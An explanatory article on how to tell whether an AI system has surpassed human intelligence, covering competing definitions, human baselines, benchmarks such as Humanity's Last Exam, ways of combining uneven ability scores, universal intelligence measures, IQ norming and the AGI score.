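# How anyone could tell that an AI system has surpassed human intelligence

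## What "smarter than humans" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do work people do with their minds, such as reading, planning or proving a theorem. For decades these systems beat people only at narrow tasks like chess, so it was easy to judge whether any of them was more intelligent than people in general. The leading systems now run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and images and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. They do some of this better than almost anyone and some of it surprisingly badly, which makes the comparison hard.

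In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. In the same month Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which contains 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and several leading models get it wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they got it right every time, across repeated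 tries and close variants.

Models have particular trouble with pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions, each answered correctly by three ordinary people working independently. A model had three tries at each question and needed only one right answer, but the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, and 27.5% of those that involved counting. Su and colleagues threw out questions that models already answered reliably, and Kelly and colleagues chose theirs partly for how startling a failure would be, so neither group's figure estimates how often a model misreads an everyday scene. Both results do show that such failures still exist in systems that help to settle famous conjectures.

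Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier". A system's *capability profile* is its set of scores on many abilities, reported separately instead of averaged. A *jagged profile* is far above human level in some abilities and below it in others. People also have jagged profiles when measured on a scale that isn't based on human ability. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that human reasoning is highly adaptable but the skull limits how much a person can store, and that we overlook our own unevenness because we made ourselves the standard.

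### Which humans

The least demanding comparison in common use is with a typical educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A *human baseline* is the score of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the AI, under stated conditions. Without one, a score such as "80% correct" doesn't show whether a system performs better or worse than people.

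A harder comparison is with the best specialist in each field. Test-makers moved towards it because easier *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, had reached *saturation*, meaning that the top systems scored too near the maximum for the test to separate them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests, and gives this as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, human experts score around 90% in their own domains, and the best model in February 2026 scored 48.4% on the whole exam. The human figure is a composite of specialists, each answering in one field, and a specialist in Roman law would presumably do very badly on the organic chemistry. A model can therefore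 answer more of the exam correctly than any individual and still fall well short of the specialists in their own fields.

Humanity working together is the hardest comparison group. People wrote the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, so even a perfect score could not put a model ahead of humanity as a whole. Surpassing the typical adult is also little evidence that a system can surpass this group. For example, a system that reads, calculates and remembers better than 99 adults in 100 might produce a passable sketch of every part of a new airliner, while the typical adult could not design any of them. But a manufacturer with thousands of engineers, suppliers and test pilots can, given ten years, deliver an airliner that flies.

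*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns a group comparison into arithmetic. It sorts tasks into families and compares an AI with teams of experts on each, under identical constraints and price caps. For each family it computes a margin:

*m* = (AI's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The AI counts as ahead in a family when the margin *m* reaches a chosen threshold, for example 2, and its coverage is the share of families in which it is ahead. Suppose a family has 25 tasks, the AI leads by 4 points on average, and the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10 ÷ √25 = 2, so *m* = 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the AI counts as ahead. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error would fall to 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 points would be enough. A high margin therefore shows that a lead is probably real but not that it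 is large, and several well-known definitions of superior intelligence require a large lead.

### The main definitions

In the oldest definition discussed here, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). The word "all" makes this definition strict, because a machine fails it if any person can match the machine at even one intellectual activity. Good cared about the threshold because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. But that argument only requires the machine to surpass humans at designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research but made mistakes counting objects could start the same process without meeting the definition.

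In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative science, social skills and wisdom. This is a slightly weaker requirement than being smarter in all fields. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But a superintelligence can be an ensemble of networked computers, so a group of AI programs might qualify even though a group of scientists does not, provided the programs form one intellect that can also do what a single person does.

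*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually refers to a lower bar, an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, objects that this definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

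Their answer is a grid that rates systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the breadth of tasks on which it does that well. Level 0, below the five levels shown here, is for software without AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
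| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent AGI" is more demanding than it sounds, because a system must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and few people have most of those skills.

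Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and short of 100%. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. A system that passes nearly everything but fails on coffee mugs could therefore count as an AGI under the first position but not the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who say the grid treats generality as either narrow or general and propose five degrees instead.

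Others doubt that a single threshold exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that there is no clear point at which AGI arrives, because abilities develop at different times, and that governments should watch for specific dangerous abilities such as expert-level virology. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, since nobody has agreed on a distribution of tasks, a way to combine scores or a fixed budget of resources. This objection is right about a single overall verdict, but anyone can still choose the tasks, the people and the budget, and report who did better. The people who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

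### Skill, learning and results

Definitions also differ on whether intelligence means skill or the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Most benchmarks measure skill, meaning how well a system currently does a given task. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is not intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. For example, two chess players may be equally strong even though one needed a thousand practice games and the other ten million. Their tournament results would not show this difference, but if both had a week to practise a new game, the first would probably win. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses Chollet's argument alongside the older science of human intelligence testing.

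Morris and colleagues make the ability to learn new skills a requirement for generality, because they think no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. The ability might hardly matter if training could cover every task anyone cares about, but they do not think it can.

Another approach is to judge a system by its results in the world. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Tests like these are hard to pass by memorising answers, but results depend on more than ability. Morris and colleagues point out that law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job, so they would judge what a system can do rather than what people have let it do. Results can also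 overstate ability, since an investor might pass Suleyman's test by luck.

### What is being compared, and on what terms

A language model on its own only turns an input into an output. The software around it, its *harness*, gives it memory, tools such as a web browser, and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and partly because people will use the whole system. They acknowledge that this makes the same model "more intelligent" in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by being given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search and reveals little about its memory. They recommend, at a minimum, giving the human participants the same tools. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest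 that it may be informative to compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety aids.

The system being tested may also be many agents working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, distinguishes three ways of being superior: doing what a person does but faster, combining many smaller intellects, and doing intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. An impressive result may not show which of these produced it. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours. Mathematicians had been stuck on it since the 1930s. Live Science put the number of AI agents at about 10,000 in its September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?*. If all of them ran throughout,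 they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. The result is still astonishing, but it came from a very large team, so it does not show how one agent compares with one mathematician.

When the team includes people, a proof shows what people and AI can do together, and determining how much the AI contributed requires separate evidence. VentureBeat observes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

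Budgets matter because extra tries can look like extra ability. If a system solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 95%. The extra tries help only if something can pick out the correct answer. A computer can do this for a formal proof, but it is much harder for a business plan.

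Equal terms are not easy to define, either. Giving both sides the same number of hours favours the faster one, while giving them the same budget favours the cheaper one, which may not be the faster. Good's definition ignores cost, so a machine that outthought everyone would still be ultraintelligent even if each question cost a billion dollars.

Speed can also serve as evidence. In August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models did not yet seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, their big speed advantage would have produced far more results. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a shortage of computing power, or of people to choose the problems and check the answers, could also limit the number of results.

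## Whether uneven abilities can be ranked

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks, the people and the budget, someone still has to decide how to combine uneven scores into an overall judgment. Suppose the comparison group scores 100 on each of three abilities, while a system scores 300 in mathematics, 150 in writing software and 60 in reading pictures. The system's mean is (300 + 150 + 60) ÷ 3 = 170, which puts it well ahead. Its geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 139, because one low score pulls down a product more than a sum. Its minimum is 60, which puts it behind. Someone who cares mostly about pictures might give them 80% of the weight and the other abilities 10% each, in which case the system scores 30 + 15 + 48 = 93, slightly below the comparison group.

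If mathematics and software share the remaining weight equally, the leader changes when pictures carry about 76% of the total. No one can tell from the scores whether that is too much. Equal weighting is also a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues made when they gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a single AGI score each.

The ranking also depends on the units each test uses. If the picture test gave ten points where it now gives one, the people would score 1,000 on it and the system 600, so the people's plain mean would be 400 and the system's 350. Resetting the people's score to 100 on every test solves this, but the result still depends on what the tester measures. Suppose the picture test measures how large a cube of blocks someone can rebuild after seeing a photograph. People manage cubes ten blocks wide and the system manages cubes six blocks wide, so it scores 60. But the larger cube contains 1,000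 blocks and the smaller one 216, so a tester who counted blocks instead of width would give the system 21.6. Its geometric mean would then drop to 99, just below the people's 100, although its abilities would be the same.

### Dominance

One profile has *dominance* over another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. This comparison needs neither weights nor common units, because the dominant profile has the higher average under any positive weights, and stretching a scale doesn't change the result as long as better performances still get higher scores. In the example, neither side dominates. If the system's picture score rose from 60 to 100, it would equal the people's score, and the system would dominate.

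One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Ranking systems this way gives what mathematicians call a partial order. The ranking is consistent, since if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Two systems with uneven abilities will often be unranked because each is better at something. Either can then come out ahead overall if the abilities where it leads get enough weight.

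Dominance is also very demanding. If a system had an independent 90% chance of beating people on each of 20 abilities, its chance of beating them on all 20 would be about 12%. Splitting "reading pictures" into counting, judging distance and telling the time would create more ways to fail. Nobody has to weight the abilities, but somebody still has to choose the list, and that choice can affect the result. Dominance does not show the size of a lead. A system one point ahead on everything would qualify, but it would not meet Good's definition, which requires it to "far surpass" any person.

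### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to fix the list and the weights in advance, for people, animals and machines alike. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions. An environment *μ*, such as a game, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

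The remaining term, 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), is the weight. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

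On this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would outrank it. It is much less clear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter describe the human brain as quite specialised and suggest that it might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the answer, because no program can work out *K* in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

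A deeper problem with the weights is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or in the theory's terms on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, which can easily reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

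In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. They gave 99.9% of the total weight to an environment where one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and another leads to none. The rules allow this because every other environment keeps some weight. Any agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001. With similar methods, they could rank an agent that does nothing almost at the top and AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter had designed to get the top score, almost at the bottom. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

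Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but they know of no principled way to pick out the natural ones. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor.

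The same paper by Leike and Hutter also shows that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a first point at which they choose differently. Some environment leads both to that point, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other, and another environment does the reverse. A brilliant chess player therefore does not dominate someone who moves at random, because some environment rewards exactly those random moves. Dominance can rank agents only when the list of tasks is limited.

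### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill is not intelligence. He rejects a single absolute scale and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a deliberately limited range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on.

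Developers can give a system skill by writing the solution into the program or by adding training data. To show how far data alone can go, Chollet describes a table that pairs an enormous number of game situations with good moves and returns the move for the nearest match. With enough entries, it could play any video game well without understanding anything about it. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

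Chollet would make the starting points comparable by building tests only on knowledge that infants seem to be born with, such as a grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. His puzzle tests, including ARC-AGI-3, follow this idea.

A language model could surpass people at many tasks and still do badly by this definition. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. But it isn't clear whether the comparison should also count what the child inherited through evolution and learned from thirteen years of seeing and touching things. A tester could instead ignore the training and measure how quickly the finished model learns a new game, which might produce a very different ranking.

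*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole idea reduces to it. That doubt seems right when the question is whether machines have surpassed people, because a system that learned slowly but now outperformed every scientist and engineer would have surpassed them in a way that matters. Chollet also faces the problem of how to weight different tasks, since he calls the value of one range of tasks over another entirely subjective. He states that he uses the tasks that matter to people.

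### Whether there is a scale at all

Some critics think "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), on the grounds that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at other kinds of thinking. Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", because every design involves trade-offs and specialists will outperform a mind that does everything.

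Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, adds an argument from the psychologist Joel Michell's work on the theory of measurement. Length is a quantity because three metres are made up of one metre and two metres. Nobody has shown that intelligence has parts that add up in this way. An IQ score only locates a person relative to a reference group, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares IQ scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which, but in unequal steps. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

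Brock's point counts against averages, including the 170 and the 139 above, which treat a score of 300 as three times a score of 100. It does not count against dominance, which requires only knowing who did better on each ability. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kevin Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates dominance with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, and hit accurately and with power, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these. So one player can clearly be better than another even though the skill has many dimensions. A reader objected that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, while nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. The lack of such a list makes the comparison uncertain rather than meaningless.

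The separate prediction about trade-offs is weaker than it looks. A trade-off limits what a designer can do with a fixed amount of resources, and people face trade-offs too. But a much larger system could still beat a smaller one at everything, as a professional decathlete might beat an untrained person in all ten events.

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the last point in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that people only think of themselves as general, and that "it's simply an illusion". He said we are bad at chess, for example, because we cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain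 could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people who evolved to hunt and gather went on to invent chess and the Boeing 747.

In February, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult.

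The two sides are mostly answering different questions, Hassabis about what a brain could learn without limits and LeCun about what it does within them. Any test of whether AI has surpassed people compares finite systems, so LeCun's view is more useful here. It also makes the task easier for machines, because if human intelligence is specialised, a system only has to be good at the limited set of things people can do to surpass it, not at every possible problem.

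Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with an intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do useful things they cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But somebody still has to decide what counts as important, which is the same problem as deciding how much weight to give each ability.

### Where jagged profiles come from

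If uneven abilities prevent a ranking, it matters whether the unevenness will last. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies of several kinds of unevenness, in which performance varied between similar tasks, fell in larger models, fell when a model reasoned for longer, or collapsed as problems got harder. A model's strengths and weaknesses may therefore depend on whether it answers quickly or reasons for an hour.

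Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, attributes jaggedness to gaps in a model's knowledge. He compares a model to a bridge with solid knowledge as its pillars and planks that sag between them. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users may likewise encounter a model's weak spots more often than its average score suggests. Doubling the number of pillars cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling up a model improves its overall level but not the shape of its unevenness. However, if spans under 6 metres are safe, the whole bridge is now safe. Similarly, a model's abilities can remain just as uneven while all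 of them rise above the human level.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) looks at training instead. Each step of training adjusts the model, and the paper treats the total adjustment as a limited supply that abilities have to share. Abilities that the training objective rewards directly get most of it. Extra training on one ability then holds back others, unless they have enough in common with it to benefit too. This is a mathematical version of Kevin Kelly's trade-off, and it has the same limit, because developers can increase the supply or direct more of it to neglected abilities. The work is theoretical and relies on strong assumptions.

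*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes AI's uneven abilities to missing data. People's writing records the results of their thinking but little of the process, such as noticing a mistake and changing course. In late 2025, the researchers asked three leading models to build an app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but filled the app with impossible positions, which they could have caught with a chess library they had already loaded.

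Mineault and colleagues also studied how success declines as tasks get longer, measuring length by how long each task takes a person. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length at which models succeed half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. But the shape of the decline stayed the same, with a model's success rate dropping from 80% to 50% when tasks become about five times as long. For people, the same drop takes a 25-fold increase. So there may be no ranking even within one ability, because models could be ahead on shorter tasks and people on the longest.

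*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows jaggedness in a game whose rules are completely known. Each board has five totals, but only one helps predict what comes next. Tsiokos trained small networks to make the prediction, then tried to read the totals from their internal states. This worked 97% to 98% of the time for the useful total and 5% to 10% of the time for the others. The networks' average error was tiny, yet on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 0.25. Some errors remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain the errors. Whether the same happens in large models is unknown.

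The remaining gaps might close with larger models, with training aimed at weak abilities, or only with new kinds of data, depending on which of these accounts is right. None of the accounts gives a reason why a particular gap must be permanent.

### The crossing as a period

If an AI system overtakes people in one ability after another, it surpasses human intelligence over a period rather than on a single date. The period begins when the system overtakes them in the first ability and ends when it overtakes them in the last. This conclusion appears in CITP's post replying to Kevin Kelly.

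The example from the start of this section shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the people's scores stay at 100 while the system's scores double every year in all three abilities.

| Rule | System's score now | When it passes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | 300 | 19 months ago |
| Plain mean | 170 | 9 months ago |
| Software alone | 150 | 7 months ago |
| Geometric mean | 139 | 6 months ago |
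| 80% weight on pictures | 93 | In 1 month |
| Pictures alone, or the minimum | 60 | In 9 months |

The machine passes humans on the first ability 28 months before it passes them on the last, so it is ahead on every ability only at the end of that period. Each way of averaging the scores gives a date somewhere in between. Two people who agree on every score could therefore disagree by more than a year about when the machine overtook humans.

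Real abilities improve at different speeds, and the gaps between crossings can be much longer. Margondai and colleagues find that when AI does overtake experts on a well-defined task, it usually goes from well below them to matching or beating them within one to two years. But the crossings are spread over decades. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, while leading models in November 2026 still miscounted coffee mugs. The date of the last crossing also depends on which abilities are on the list. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, so anyone who counts cooking and cleaning as uses of intelligence should expect a later date than someone who counts only desk work.

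## Intelligence tests made for people

People, like AI systems, are better at some things than others. For more than a century, psychologists have combined these uneven abilities into a single IQ score, which is a fairly good predictor of how people will do at school and at work. An obvious way to compare an AI system with people is to give it the same kind of test.

### How an IQ score works

An IQ test is a set of short tasks, such as defining words, continuing patterns and repeating lists of digits. The number of correct answers means little by itself, so the test's publisher first gives the test to a *norming sample*, a group of people who represent a wider population. The publisher works out what percentage of the sample each result is higher than, then maps those percentages onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores higher than half the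 sample gets an IQ of 100, higher than 84% gets 115, and higher than about 98% gets 130.

An IQ is only a rank, so if everyone became twice as good at every task and the publisher normed the test again, the average would still be 100. Publishers also norm tests separately for each age group, and it isn't clear which group a language model belongs to.

The scale has no data above the best people in the sample. If the sample has 2,000 people, the best of them has an IQ of about 149. The publisher can give higher scores only by assuming that the bell curve continues beyond the data. On that assumption, an IQ of 160 is one person in about 32,000, and an IQ of 195 is one in about eight billion, or roughly the single most able person alive. An IQ of 250 would be one person in 10²³, which is far more people than have ever lived. So a system better than everyone would have no meaningful IQ, and nobody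 could use IQ to measure how far ahead it was. The questions also impose a limit, because a system that answers all of them correctly gets the top score whether they were fairly easy or trivial for it.

One number works reasonably well for people because their abilities go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians summarise this with a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that the factor accounts for is:

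share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If people take ten tests and the average correlation between tests is 0.45, a single general factor accounts for about 50% of the variance in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for people, and notes that the factor also predicts education, job performance and health. Psychologists still disagree about why the scores correlate. Some think there is one underlying capacity, while others think that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of many smaller abilities.

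Either way, the correlations let a tester infer abilities the test didn't measure. Someone who is good at vocabulary and number series is probably also good at arranging blocks. This inference is much riskier with a language model, because a model can define almost any word and still fail to count the mugs in a picture.

### The AGI score

One response is to test a wide range of abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical analysis of human test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as remembering a story, at the bottom. In the paper's AGI score, ten broad abilities count for up to 10% each, and 100% means that a system matches a well-educated adult.

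| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

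Long-term memory storage means learning from recent experience and retaining what was learned, such as the gist of a film or a correction from a user. Both models scored zero on every part of it. These results are from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so one system's score of 57% does not reflect the current state of AI.

The score can show that a system falls short of an educated adult, but not how far a system exceeds one. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved famous conjectures would score no higher there. If that successor still could not store memories, its overall score could not exceed 90%.

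The total is a plain average. With a geometric mean, the single zero would bring GPT-5's whole score down to zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it lets excellence in one ability make up for total failure in another. Fourati's alternative uses a whole family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

*s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages of full marks, and *p* sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily, at *p* = −1. Fourati calculates 58% for GPT-5 at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at both −0.5 and −1. The final measure is the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

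The 16% should be zero. It is higher only because Fourati replaces the zero for memory storage with one millionth of full marks so that the formulas still work. The result depends heavily on this floor. With the ten scores in the table, a floor of one millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, a floor of one billionth gives 8%, and a floor of 1% gives 39%. The final 24% depends less on the floor and would fall only to about 22% without one.

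Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its plain mean would be 60% instead of 57%, and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of zero. As evidence for the stricter measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because scores on any benchmark depend on how hard its makers chose to make it.

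Strict averages also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning combines its scores on five skills, including a zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati also takes a geometric mean within reasoning, the 70% falls to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights.

The missing memory matters more for some tasks than for others. A system that retains nothing from one day to the next would do poorly on a year-long project, but it could still prove a theorem in one sitting. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than any average of them for predicting how well a system will do a particular task.

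### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the separate scores and measuring each against real people. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
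- problem solving
- social cognition

They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they would measure it across all the faculties. They also judge what a system achieves regardless of how, so a system that kept its memories in a file could do well on memory.

The testers would write new tasks and keep them private, since a system that had seen the answers during training could succeed without the ability being tested. They would vary the difficulty and format, and an independent group would check both the tasks and the results. The human sample would be adults who had finished upper secondary school, and the testers would then report what percentage of them the system beat on each faculty.

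The result is a capability profile of ten percentiles. A system below the sample median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. Scoring above the median on all ten is a clear test of whether AI has passed the typical adult. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems and give no results for real ones. They say good tests are still largely missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

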